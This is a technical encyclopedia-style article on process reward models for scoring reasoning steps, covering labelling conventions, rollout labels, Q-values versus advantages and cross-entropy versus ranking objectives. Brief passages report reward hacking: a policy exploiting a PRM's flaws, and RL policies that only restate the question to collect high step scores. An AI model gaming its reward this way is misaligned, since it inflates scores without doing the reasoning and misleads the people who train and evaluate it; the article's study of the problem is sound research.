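# Process reward models: classification and ranking objectives for scoring reasoning steps

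## Reasoning steps, verifiers and best-of-n selection

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a worked solution, usually one from a large language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Most research on PRMs concerns mathematics, because a program can check the final answer to a maths problem. The scores help to pick the best of many sampled solutions, to guide the language model as it writes, and to train it further. Most developers train PRMs to classify steps as correct or incorrect, while others train them to rank steps from better to worse. Researchers disagree about which approach yields more useful scores.

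### A three-step example

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems. In one of them Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. How many cookies does each person get? A correct solution takes three lines:

1. Four batches of two dozen make 4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies.
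2. A dozen is 12, so there are 12 × 8 = 96 cookies.
3. Each of the 16 people gets 96 / 16 = 6 cookies.

Each line is a step, meaning one unit of written reasoning, and the 6 at the end is the final answer. A prefix is the question plus the steps so far, such as the question with line 1, or with lines 1 and 2. The solution is the whole chain, including the final answer.

The language model that writes the solution is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that chooses the next action in a given situation. Here the situation is the prefix and the action is the next step. A policy usually samples its text from a probability distribution, so it can write a different solution to the same question each time.

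Suppose the policy writes two more solutions to Beth's problem. One treats a dozen as 10, gets 80 cookies in its second step, and answers 80 / 16 = 5. The other adds the first two numbers in the question and answers 4 + 2 = 6, which is correct, but the reasoning is meaningless. A verifier is a second model that estimates which of these solutions are correct.

### Outcome labels and step labels

A verifier can be an outcome reward model (ORM), which gives one score to a whole solution, or a PRM, which scores every step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines the ORM's output for a question $q$ and a solution $x$ as $p = \text{ORM}(q, x)$, the probability that the final answer is correct. It defines the PRM's output as $p_t = \text{PRM}([q, x_{1:t-1}], x_t)$, the probability that step $x_t$ is correct given the question and the preceding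 steps.

The labels matter more here than the architecture. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier, an early ORM, made a prediction after every token (a word or piece of a word). *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) trained an ORM that made a prediction after every step. In both cases, every position in a solution had the same label, based only on whether the final answer was right. A program can easily produce such labels, but they are wrong for the solution that adds 4 and 2. Step labels catch that solution, but they require human annotators or an automatic substitute, such as sampling many completions from a prefix and counting how many succeed.

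Most step-labelled datasets also follow a convention about what happens after a mistake. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a solution and had them mark the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. A major mistake was a step with incorrect information, or a step that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Every step before it then received the label "correct", and that step and all later ones received the label "incorrect". Beth's three solutions would look like this:

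| Solution | ORM label | Step labels |
|---|---|---|
| 8 dozen, 96 cookies, 6 each | correct | correct, correct, correct |
| 8 dozen, 80 cookies, 5 each | incorrect | correct, incorrect, incorrect |
| 4 + 2 = 6 each | correct | incorrect |

The third step of the second solution is a sound division, but it still counts as incorrect because it starts from 80. A step's label therefore applies to the whole prefix ending with that step, so the labels of one solution can only be a run of "correct" followed by a run of "incorrect". Independent labels on six steps could form 64 patterns, but the convention allows only seven, one for each possible position of the first error and one for no error at all. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (Li and Li, 2024) illustrates its method with one of these seven patterns, three correct steps followed by three incorrect ones. The convention cannot record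 that a later step corrects the error.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) gave their PRM no labels beyond the first error so that they could compare it cleanly with an ORM. Step labels and outcome labels then carry the same information for a correct solution, and for an incorrect one the step labels add only the location of the first mistake. Stopping at the first error also reduced the annotators' work.

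### From a raw output to a probability

A neural network's raw output is a number $z$ that can be anything from very negative to very positive. To read it as a probability, developers pass it through the sigmoid function:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid maps an output of 0 to 0.5, an output of 2 to about 0.88, and an output of 4 to about 0.98. Its inverse recovers the raw output from the resulting probability $p$ as $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is called the logit, or log-odds, of $p$. The sigmoid always rises, so sorting steps by logit or by probability gives the same order, but the gaps between scores change. Going from a logit of 0 to 2 adds 0.38 to the probability, while going from 2 to 4 adds only 0.10. The choice between logits and probabilities therefore matters whenever a method adds scores, multiplies them or compares the gaps between them.

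In language models, "logit" has a second, closely related meaning, which is the raw output for each token in the vocabulary. Many verifiers are language models and compute their score from these logits. Cobbe and colleagues reserved one token for the score and rescaled its logit. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes other verifiers that compare the logits of the words "yes" and "no". If those logits are $a$ and $b$, the score is $e^a/(e^a + e^b) = \sigma(a - b)$, so $a - b$ takes the place of $z$.

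### Choosing among solutions

The simplest use of a verifier is best-of-n selection, which samples n solutions, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. A PRM scores individual steps, so it needs an aggregation rule, such as taking the product or minimum, to produce one score per solution. Drawing more samples makes the policy more likely to produce a correct solution, but also more likely to produce a wrong one that the verifier scores highly. With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy improved up to about 400 samples per problem and then declined.

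Majority voting needs no verifier. It picks the most common final answer among the samples, assuming that correct solutions reach the same answer while mistakes lead to different ones. If six of ten solutions to Beth's problem end in 6, three in 5 and one in 8, the vote returns 6. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) reported large gains on arithmetic problems from voting over 40 samples per problem, compared with using a single chain of reasoning. Uesato and colleagues weighted each vote by the verifier's estimated probability, which lowered the error rate by about one percentage point compared with keeping the top-scoring solution.

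Step-level beam search uses the PRM before any solution is complete. The policy proposes several next steps, the PRM scores them, and the search keeps the few best prefixes and extends only those until they reach final answers. Uesato and colleagues used the narrowest version to generate training data, sampling 96 candidates for each next step and keeping only the best. But when they re-ranked at every step to choose answers at test time, the error rate was one to two points higher than when they scored whole solutions. The value of search seems to depend on the question. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) found that the best way to use extra computation varied with difficulty, and that adapting the method to each question was more than four times as efficient as best-of-n.

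### Origins, 2021 to 2023

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that, with their full training set, a 6-billion-parameter policy with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without one. They trained the verifier only on whether each solution's final answer was correct. A year later, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used the same GSM8K problems to test whether labels on the steps would work better.

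Uesato and colleagues found that the PRM barely beat the ORM on final answers. When each model chose among 96 solutions with a weighted vote, the PRM left 14.1% of problems with a wrong final answer and the ORM 14.8%, against 22.3% for plain majority voting. Raters also looked for bad reasoning behind right answers, and found some in 3.5% of cases with the PRM and 4.4% with the ORM. That gap is much smaller than the uncertainty in the ratings. Depending on whether one rater or both had to flag an error, the PRM's figure ran from 0.5% to 6.5% and the ORM's from 0.6% to 8.3%. The two models were also not independent, because the human-labelled set was small (1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels) and the researchers therefore started the PRM from the ORM's parameters. The ORM's predictions agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it had trained on. This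 suggests that an ORM may learn much of what a PRM learns on easy problems, although the researchers cautioned that the effect might be specific to their dataset.

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, reran the comparison with a stronger base model, far more human feedback and harder problems, taken from the MATH dataset of competition mathematics. They fine-tuned both the policy and the verifiers from the base version of GPT-4. Annotators marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were ambiguous or technically valid but unhelpful. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers deliberately showed annotators "convincing" failures rather than a random sample of the policy's solutions. These were solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, so the PRM had to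 be mistaken about at least one step in each.

This time the PRM clearly outperformed the other reward model. The table shows the share of problems solved, with best-of-n selection used for the two reward models. The second test used recent Advanced Placement science and calculus exams and AMC mathematics contest questions to check whether the result held outside MATH.

| Test | PRM | ORM | Majority voting |
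|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 500 problems, 1,860 samples each | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| AP and AMC, 234 problems, 100 samples each | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

On MATH the PRM's lead also widened as the number of samples grew. However, the two models were trained on quite different data. The ORM's training set was about ten times larger and sampled uniformly, while the PRM's was heavily skewed towards wrong answers. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller, controlled experiment in which the large PRM replaced the human annotators. They trained small reward models on identical solutions and varied only the labels: step labels from the large PRM, whole-solution labels from the large PRM, or a check of the final answer. Whole-solution labels beat the final-answer check, presumably because they penalised lucky answers like 4 + 2 = 6. Step labels beat both at every size of training set, so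 the advantage of process supervision cannot come only from catching lucky answers.

The absolute percentages in these early results are no guide to current systems, but the results set the pattern for later work, which mostly still trains PRMs as classifiers and still tests them with best-of-n. They also made PRMs relevant to AI safety. In its announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI argued that step-level feedback rewards a model for reasoning that humans endorse, whereas outcome feedback may reward a bad process that happens to produce a good outcome. OpenAI added that nobody yet knew how far the findings would apply beyond mathematics.

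### Current uses and test sets

A 2025 survey by Zheng and colleagues found PRMs being used to re-rank finished solutions, guide search and supply step-by-step rewards for reinforcement learning. Applications had spread from mathematics to code, images, robotics and software agents. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compares design choices using best-of-n with eight samples. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) has the PRM estimate how reliable its own score is, and uses both the score and the estimate to decide which prefix to continue and when to stop. *BioPRM* (2026) checks the steps of biological laboratory protocols.

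*VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy trained directly on PRM scores can learn to exploit the PRM's flaws, which raises the reward without improving the reasoning. Best-of-n selection is less prone to this problem because it leaves the policy unchanged, but it still depends on accurate scores. According to *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026), PRMs are least accurate on complex tasks and on tasks unlike their training data.

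Comparisons of PRMs often use four test sets. MATH500, the 500 MATH problems that Lightman and colleagues held back from training, measures how often the chosen solution has the right final answer. GSM-Plus measures the same thing on altered GSM8K problems, for instance with changed numbers or irrelevant details, to test whether performance drops. ProcessBench measures whether a model can find the earliest error in solutions to problems up to competition level. PRMBench, with more than 6,000 problems and 80,000 step labels, measures how well a model detects different types of flaw, such as redundant or unsound steps.

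PRM training objectives fall into two families. A classification objective fits the model's predicted probability that a step is correct to that step's label, usually with a cross-entropy loss. A ranking objective trains the model to score better steps above worse ones, within a single solution or among alternative next steps from the same prefix.

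## What a step score can measure

The meaning of a PRM's scores depends on what its labels measure, while the loss function determines how the model fits those labels. Researchers have used three main targets: whether a step is correct, how likely the policy is to reach the right answer after it, and how much the step changed that likelihood. The targets mostly agree on clean solutions to easy problems, but on harder problems they can rank the same two steps in opposite orders.

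### Correctness, Q-value and advantage

Let $x$ be the question, $a_t$ the step at position $t$, and $s_t = (x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$ the prefix before that step.

Correctness is a yes-or-no property of the text. In the local sense, $a_t$ is correct if it follows from $s_t$. Most datasets use a stricter definition that also requires the earlier steps to be free of error. Neither definition depends on a policy, so a correctness label stays valid whichever model writes the next step.

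The Q-value is a forecast about a named policy $\pi$:

$$Q^\pi(s_t, a_t) = \Pr(\text{correct final answer} \mid s_t, a_t, \text{ with } \pi \text{ writing the rest})$$

A step's Q-value is the probability that a given policy will reach a correct final answer if it continues from that step. The same step can therefore have a high Q-value for a strong policy and a low one for a weak policy. Li and Li use the logit of this probability.

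The advantage measures progress, meaning the change in the chance of success that a step brings:

$$A^\pi(s_t, a_t) = Q^\pi(s_t, a_t) - V^\pi(s_t)$$

Here $V^\pi(s_t)$ is the chance of success before the policy has chosen its next step. Writing a step only appends text to the prefix, so $V^\pi(s_t)$ equals the Q-value of the previous step, and an advantage is the difference between two neighbouring Q-values. (This is exact for probabilities. It does not hold in general for logits, because the logit of an average differs from the average of the logits.) Over a finished solution of $H$ steps the intermediate terms cancel:

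$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} A^\pi(s_t, a_t) = Q^\pi(s_H, a_H) - V^\pi(x)$$

The last Q-value is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The advantages of all the steps therefore add up to the outcome minus the policy's initial chance of answering the question correctly.

### Four hard cases

Beth's cookie problem can show where the targets separate. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration.

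| Step | Correct? | Chance before | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy restates the question | yes | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| The policy writes 12 × 8 = 86, a slip it often notices | no | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| The policy divides 80 / 16 = 5, having taken a dozen to be 10 | locally yes, as a prefix no | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| The policy shares out one batch, 24 / 16 = 1.5 cookies each, but it tends to round halves | yes | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.40 |

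A step that restates the question is correct but useless. Its Q-value is high only because the problem is easy. Its advantage is zero, and this is the one score that reflects that the step contributes nothing.

The slip in 12 × 8 is an error by any standard of correctness, but the policy still succeeds more often than not. If a later step corrects the product to 96, the policy's chance of success might rise from 0.60 to 0.95, an advantage of +0.35. First-error labels still mark that step incorrect.

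Dividing 80 by 16 has only a slightly negative advantage because most of the drop in the chance of a correct answer came earlier, when the policy took a dozen to be 10. Advantages can therefore help locate the first error, but they are little help in judging whether a later step relies on correct premises.

Sharing out one batch at a time is a sound method, since 1.5 × 4 = 6, but this policy handles it badly, so the step has a lower Q-value and a lower advantage than the arithmetic slip. With a policy that is good at fractions, the order would probably reverse. Someone using this policy to search for answers may want to steer it away from fractions, but someone checking a written solution has no reason to penalise the method.

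### Labels from rollouts

Correctness labels require a judge who can assess the reasoning. Q-value labels only require known final answers and a lot of sampling. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, set out the procedure that later work commonly follows. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, an idea they took from Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that evaluates a position by playing it out. Their procedure has four stages:

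1. Language models write solutions to problems with known answers, and a program splits the solutions into steps.
2. From the end of each step, a "completer" model writes $N$ rollouts. Wang and colleagues used eight.
3. A program checks how many rollouts, $K$, reach the known answer.
4. The step receives a hard label of 1 if any rollout succeeds and 0 otherwise, or a soft label of $K/N$.

This produced about 170,000 labelled solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. The researchers trained their PRM on the hard labels for convenience, because they could then use ordinary language-model training with two special tokens for "has potential" and "no potential".

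Hard labels distort the Q-value in a predictable way. If a prefix has a true chance of success $p$, and rollouts are independent, then

$$\Pr(\text{hard label} = 1) = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

A hard label marks a step correct if at least one rollout from it reaches the right answer. Suppose a solver takes a dozen to be 10, but each rollout from that step still has probability $p = 0.1$ of reaching the right answer. With eight rollouts, all of them fail with probability $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$, so the wrong step is marked correct 57% of the time. This rises to 94% at $p = 0.3$ and to more than 99% at $p = 0.5$. The opposite mistake occurs on difficult problems, where a flawless prefix with a 5% chance of success is marked incorrect 66% of the time.

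More rollouts do not solve the first problem. With 16 rollouts, the prefix with a 10% chance is marked correct 81% of the time, and with 64 it is almost always marked correct. The label then records only whether success is possible at all. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this when they checked labels against 160 steps they had annotated by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, hard labels were 86% accurate at four rollouts but less accurate with more rollouts, which they attributed to false positives.

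Soft labels don't have this bias, since $K/N$ equals $p$ on average, but a single label is noisy, with a standard deviation of about 0.18 at $p = 0.5$ with eight rollouts. In the same check, soft labels moved closer to the human annotations as the number of rollouts increased, but the verifier performed about equally well with either kind of label. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) also trained on the success percentages directly.

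Other methods keep more of the information in the count of successful completions. Jiao, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Planning-based Reasoning via Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing*, developed a similar procedure at the same time as Math-Shepherd and applied it to logical reasoning as well as mathematics. Their PRM predicts a probability for each possible number of successes. A step's score is the predicted probability of at least $C$ successes, and setting $C$ above 1 guards against lucky completions.

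*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* models the chance of success as a Beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1, and trains its PRM to make the observed count $K$ likely. With $N$ fixed, ordinary cross-entropy on $K/N$ is already equivalent to fitting a binomial count, so the method's main addition is the width of the distribution, which estimates reliability. On visual reasoning problems, best-of-16 selection accuracy rose by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 points, depending on the base model. The selection rule also penalised uncertain steps, so the gain does not come from the treatment of labels alone.

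Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, change the target itself. They start from an objective common in language-model training, which rewards correct answers but penalises the policy for moving away from its initial version $\pi_0$. With outcome $r$ equal to 1 or 0, the value of a prefix under this objective is

$$\frac{1}{\eta} \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{\eta r}\right] = \frac{1}{\eta} \ln\left(1 - p + p\,e^{\eta}\right)$$

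The expectation is over rollouts from $\pi_0$, and a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. The value approaches the soft label as $\eta$ approaches zero and the hard label as $\eta$ grows. For $p = 0.1$, the value is about 0.25 at $\eta = 2$ and 0.77 at $\eta = 10$, the two settings in the main experiments. The researchers reported best-of-n gains of about 1% on GSM8K and 2–3% on MATH over existing PRMs. However, exact values would select the same solutions as the plain Q-value, because the value always rises with $p$ and each solution was scored by its lowest-scoring step. The gain must therefore come from how the new target affects training.

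### Rollout labels against human and model judgements

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that rollout labels suit a value model, which predicts future success, rather than a PRM, which judges whether the current step is correct. They compared PRMs trained on rollout labels, on judgements by a 72-billion-parameter language model, and on the human labels in PRM800K.

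| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (new data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Model judge (same new data) | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Humans (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Best-of-8 accuracy is averaged over seven benchmarks. The ProcessBench F1 score combines how often a PRM finds the first error in flawed solutions with how often it accepts correct ones. The PRM trained on human labels scored highest on ProcessBench with the fewest samples, while the one trained on the new rollout labels scored highest on best-of-8.

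The best-of-8 ranking is weak evidence for rollouts. The scores of the last three rows differ by only one point, and all the PRMs did worse than majority voting, which scored 66.2. Best-of-8 also gives full credit for a right answer with bad reasoning, so a PRM that correctly rejects such a solution can lose points. ProcessBench contains 259 solutions of this kind to problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data found the error in 1.2% of them, and the one trained on human labels found it in 28.2%.

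The ProcessBench gap is larger, but the human labels cover different solutions written by a different policy, so comparisons with them don't isolate label quality. The rollout and judge labels cover the same 860,000 samples, which makes the judge's 6.4-point lead more reliable, although it depends on the judge and the completer used. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on the new rollout data accepted only 54% of the sound solutions, against 95% for the judge-trained PRM, as one would expect if the rollout-trained PRM had learned to treat a problem's difficulty as a sign of a flawed solution.

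Zhang and colleagues then combined the two sources by keeping only the solutions where the rollout labels and the judge's labels marked the error at the same step, which left about 40% of the data. On ProcessBench, a model trained on this subset did as well as one trained on the judge's labels and clearly better than one trained on the rollout labels.

In a larger experiment with three million samples, hard and soft rollout labels performed similarly before this filtering, but hard labels did substantially better on both tests after it. The researchers' explanation is that a correct step should score 1, but a soft label can be much lower just because the remaining work is difficult. They describe training with cross-entropy on hard labels and squared error on soft labels, so the loss may account for part of the difference.

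They also tried stricter hard labels, requiring more of the eight rollouts to succeed. Performance worsened as the threshold rose, so counting any success as correct worked best. If the aim is to label correctness, a stricter rule would mislabel many sound steps on hard problems, which may explain this result despite the 57% figure above. For example, a sound prefix with a 30% chance of success per rollout passes the one-success rule 94% of the time, but passes a rule requiring at least five successes only 6% of the time.

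### The case for measuring progress

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) reject correctness as the goal for a different reason. A policy may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to an answer, so they want step scores that help the policy find the answer. They also argue that Q-values are a poor guide for this because a Q-value mixes how good a step is with how promising the prefix before it already was.

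Their example is a beam search that keeps two prefixes. One candidate step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 but starts from a promising prefix. Another raises the chance by 0.20 from a less promising one. Ranking by Q-value keeps the first and discards the second, even though the second made progress. This problem arises only when the search compares steps from different prefixes. For alternative next steps from the same prefix, $V^\pi(s_t)$ is the same, so Q-values and advantages give the same order.

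The choice of policy matters too. Policy-gradient training, a standard form of reinforcement learning, already uses the policy's own advantages, so adding them again as step rewards brings no new information. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress under a separate policy $\mu$, the "prover", and score a step by

$$Q^\pi(s_t, a_t) + \alpha A^\mu(s_t, a_t)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy under improvement and $\alpha$ sets the weight of progress. A prover that almost always fails gives advantages near zero, and so does one that can succeed from anywhere. Using a strong prover's Q-values instead was worse. In reinforcement learning it led to policies that only rephrased the question, because every restatement earned a high score.

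A best-of-K prover samples $K$ completions and keeps a correct one if there is one, so its chance of success is $1 - (1 - Q^\pi)^K$. If two steps have Q-values of 0.1 and 0.2 under $\pi$, the prover's chances with $K = 4$ are 0.34 and 0.59, which widens the gap from 0.10 to 0.25. With $K = 32$ they are 0.97 and above 0.99, and the gap almost vanishes. In the search experiments, $K = 4$ worked best, ahead of 2 and 32. The same formula applies to hard labels, so a hard label from eight rollouts is in effect a sample from a best-of-8 prover, which magnifies differences between unpromising prefixes and shrinks those between promising ones.

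The accompanying theorem gives two conditions for a useful prover. Its advantages must vary enough across the steps that $\pi$ proposes, and they must not conflict too strongly with $\pi$'s own advantages. A weaker policy can meet both. The proof assumes exact knowledge of $Q^\pi$ and $A^\mu$ at every prefix, a separate set of adjustable probabilities for each prefix, and small updates. The researchers note that replacing advantages with Q-values changes nothing in this idealised update, because the two differ only by a constant at each prefix, which cancels. The theorem supports their choice of prover, but not their preference for advantages over Q-values.

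That preference rests on experiments on MATH with Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Beam search with the combined score was more than 8% more accurate than best-of-n with an ORM, but this comparison changes the search method as well as the score. Beam search with the combined score was also about eight times more compute-efficient than beam search with $Q^\pi$ alone. In reinforcement learning, training with the combined score gave more than 7% higher accuracy than training on outcomes alone. The researchers used advantages only to guide the search and still chose the final answer by its Q-value.

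Progress labels can also be produced without rollouts. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a verifier on outcomes only, applies it after every step, and labels steps by the relative change in its confidence. A drop beyond a chosen threshold marks the first error. This saves the compute needed to generate completions, but the labels can only be as good as the outcome verifier.

### A theorem on advantages, and replies for Q-values

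Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a more general result in favour of advantages. They consider a learner that knows how steps lead to new states but does not know the reward. If it uses the advantage function of any policy $\mu$, however poor, as its step reward and maximises the total, the resulting policy is also optimal for the true reward. For written solutions, this follows from the cancellation shown earlier, because the total advantage is the outcome minus $V^\mu(x)$, and $V^\mu(x)$ does not depend on the solution.

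The theorem also applies to imperfect estimates. It bounds the loss in performance by the sum of two terms. The first depends on how far the policy falls short of the best total. The second grows with the estimation error and the number of steps, and also depends on coverage, meaning how well the data represent the prefixes that other policies might reach. Good coverage is a demanding assumption for language models. Jia and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper that when the current state contains all the text so far, covering every state is as hard as covering every whole solution.

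They also prove that Q-functions can fail as step rewards, producing suboptimal policies in some cases. A small example shows the basic difficulty. Suppose a policy has a 60% chance on a question, and consider two three-step solutions:

| Solution | Q-values | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| Right answer | 0.3, 0.4, 1 | 1.7 | 0.4 |

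Adding Q-values favours the wrong solution because it looked promising for longer, while adding advantages favours the right one.

One argument for Q-values is that they don't have to be added up. In best-of-n selection, the solutions are already complete, and a solution's total advantage equals its last Q-value minus a constant for the question. With exact scores, ranking by either quantity therefore selects the same solution. The theorem is about rewards for training a policy, and gives no reason to prefer advantages for this kind of selection.

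If training scores answers only as right or wrong and fixes the number of steps, a policy that perfectly maximises summed Q-values would still answer correctly whenever it starts with a non-zero chance of success. The chance of success from any prefix is an average over the possible next steps, so at least one next step keeps that chance as high or raises it. Following such steps leads to a correct answer and a higher total than any path that ends in a wrong one. Real policies are not perfect maximisers, and they can vary the length of their solutions, so rewarding them for restating the question is still a practical danger.

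Advantages are also harder to estimate. Subtracting one independent soft label from another doubles the variance, so near $p = 0.5$, eight rollouts per prefix give an advantage with a standard deviation of 0.25. Reducing that to 0.05 would take about 200. Many useful steps change the chance of success by less than 0.25, so with eight rollouts their labels would often have the wrong sign.

Li and Li reply on theoretical grounds that a model of Q-values already defines a progress reward, the difference between neighbouring values. They also use the Q-values of an ideal policy, so that the target doesn't depend on one weak policy, and derive how these values order the steps within a solution. An ideal policy would handle fractions well, so Beth's 1.5 cookies would no longer count against a sound method. But every step would have the same high Q-value under a policy that could also recover from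 every mistake. Li and Li rule this out by assuming that the ideal policy succeeds more often from a correct prefix than from a wrong one.

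## Cross-entropy classification of steps and the case against it

Most developers train PRMs with cross-entropy, the usual loss for a classifier that chooses between two labels. Critics say that it treats the steps of a solution independently, gives falling scores to successive correct steps, leaves incorrect steps with scores that are too high, and favours the more common label. Each criticism is partly true, but a classifier that fits its labels well already ranks steps by how likely they are to be correct. The strength of the case against cross-entropy therefore depends largely on how far real PRMs fall short of a good fit.

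### The loss and its minimiser

Let $c_t$ be the label of step $t$, equal to 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", and let $p_t = \sigma(z_t)$ be the probability of "correct" that the PRM computes from its raw output $z_t$. For a solution of $H$ steps, the cross-entropy loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big[c_t \log p_t + (1-c_t)\log(1-p_t)\Big]$$

Only one of the two terms is nonzero at each step. If the PRM predicts 0.9 for a correct step, the loss is $-\log 0.9 \approx 0.11$. The same prediction for an incorrect step gives a loss of $-\log 0.1 \approx 2.30$, which grows without limit as the prediction approaches 1.

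Training adjusts $z_t$ according to the gradient of this cost. The derivative of $\log\sigma(z)$ is $1-\sigma(z)$, and the derivative of $\log(1-\sigma(z))$ is $-\sigma(z)$, so for a single step

$$\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial z_t} = -c_t(1-p_t) + (1-c_t)\,p_t = p_t - c_t$$

where $\ell_t$ is that step's cost. The gradient is the prediction minus the label. At a prediction of 0.9, a correct step pushes the raw output up with a force of 0.1, and an incorrect step pushes it down with a force of 0.9.

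The label is not always certain from the text. Suppose that a step with a given prefix has probability $\rho$ of carrying the label "correct". The average gradient is then $p - \rho$, which is zero only when $p = \rho$. The ideal output is therefore the conditional probability that the label is "correct", given the question, the earlier steps and the step itself. Any other prediction has an excess cost of

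$$\rho\log\frac{\rho}{p} + (1-\rho)\log\frac{1-\rho}{1-p} \;\geq\; 2\,(p-\rho)^2$$

so a small excess cost means that the prediction is close to $\rho$.

With human first-error labels, $\rho$ is the probability that an annotator finds no mistake up to and including this step. With hard labels from eight rollouts, it is the probability that at least one rollout reaches the right answer.

### Are the steps independent?

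Li and Li object that cross-entropy treats each step independently and ignores how the steps of a solution depend on one another. This is true of the loss in a narrow sense, because each term uses only the prediction and label for one step. If a correct step scores 0.7 and the incorrect step after it scores 0.6, the loss is the same as if the two steps came from different solutions.

The predictions are not independent. The PRM reads the question and all the earlier steps before it scores the current one, so its score for "80 / 16 = 5" in Beth's cookie problem can reflect the solver's earlier mistake of treating a dozen as 10. The scores also share the same parameters, so a training update for one step changes the scores of others. The first-error convention makes the labels depend on earlier steps too.

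The dependence between labels also doesn't bias the ideal scores. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the items are correlated, so the expected loss is still minimized when each $p_t$ equals its own $\rho_t$. Correlation does reduce the amount of information in the data, so a dataset with hundreds of thousands of step labels is effectively smaller than it looks. Six independent yes-or-no labels can carry six bits, but the convention allows only seven label patterns for a six-step solution, which can carry at most $\log_2 7 \approx 2.8$ bits.

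The loss also makes no use of the fact that labels can only change from "correct" to "incorrect". Nothing in it prevents a PRM from scoring step 3 at 0.5 and step 4 at 0.9. Sometimes this is sensible, because step 4 may contain a check that confirms step 3. On average, however, the ideal score cannot rise. If $s_{t+1}$ is the prefix that ends with step $t$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\rho_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1}] = \Pr(c_{t+1}=1 \mid s_{t+1}) \leq \Pr(c_t=1 \mid s_{t+1}) = \rho_t$$

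because a step can only carry the label "correct" if the step before it does. A PRM trained with cross-entropy has to learn this regularity from examples. With plenty of data that is no obstacle, but with little data it is a real disadvantage compared with a method that builds the constraint in.

### Falling scores along correct steps

The same inequality explains the second complaint. Li and Li prove, under their assumptions about an ideal policy, that Q-values rise from one correct step to the next. In a solution they examine in detail, the first three steps are correct, but their cross-entropy PRM's scores fall from 0.916 to 0.882 to 0.848. They say this contradicts the theorem.

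It is a contradiction only if the PRM is supposed to estimate Q-values. Suppose a policy writes six-step solutions, has a 10% chance of making an error at each step, and never recovers from one.

| After step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of prefixes still free of error | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Chance of success if the prefix is free of error | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

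A classifier that could not detect any errors would do best to output the first row. Those values fall with position because each new step may contain a hidden mistake. The second row rises because fewer steps remain in which to make a mistake, but it assumes that the prefix is correct. To predict success, a PRM that could not detect errors would have to multiply the two rows, which gives 0.53 at every step. So a Q-value model will show the rise in Li and Li's theorem only to the extent that it can tell correct prefixes from incorrect ones.

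The scores fall more slowly when the classifier detects more errors. If it recognises 80% of errors, a step that looks sound is sound with probability $0.9/(0.9 + 0.02) \approx 0.978$, and three such steps in a row score 0.978, 0.957 and 0.936. The scores in Li and Li's example fall by about 4% per step, as they would if each step that looked sound had a 4% chance of containing an error. That is a plausible level of doubt for a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, though one solution is not enough to show that it is the right level.

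Li and Li also tested whether the chance of success rises. They took 256 solutions, half of them correct and half incorrect, and had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write 32 completions from each prefix. The success rate rose along correct steps and was generally above 0.5, while for incorrect steps it was generally below 0.15. This supports their theorem and is compatible with a classifier whose scores fall, since the two quantities measure different things. Across the test solutions, their ranking-trained model, the Process Q-value Model (PQM), put the steps in the same order as the cross-entropy PRM only 29% of the time.

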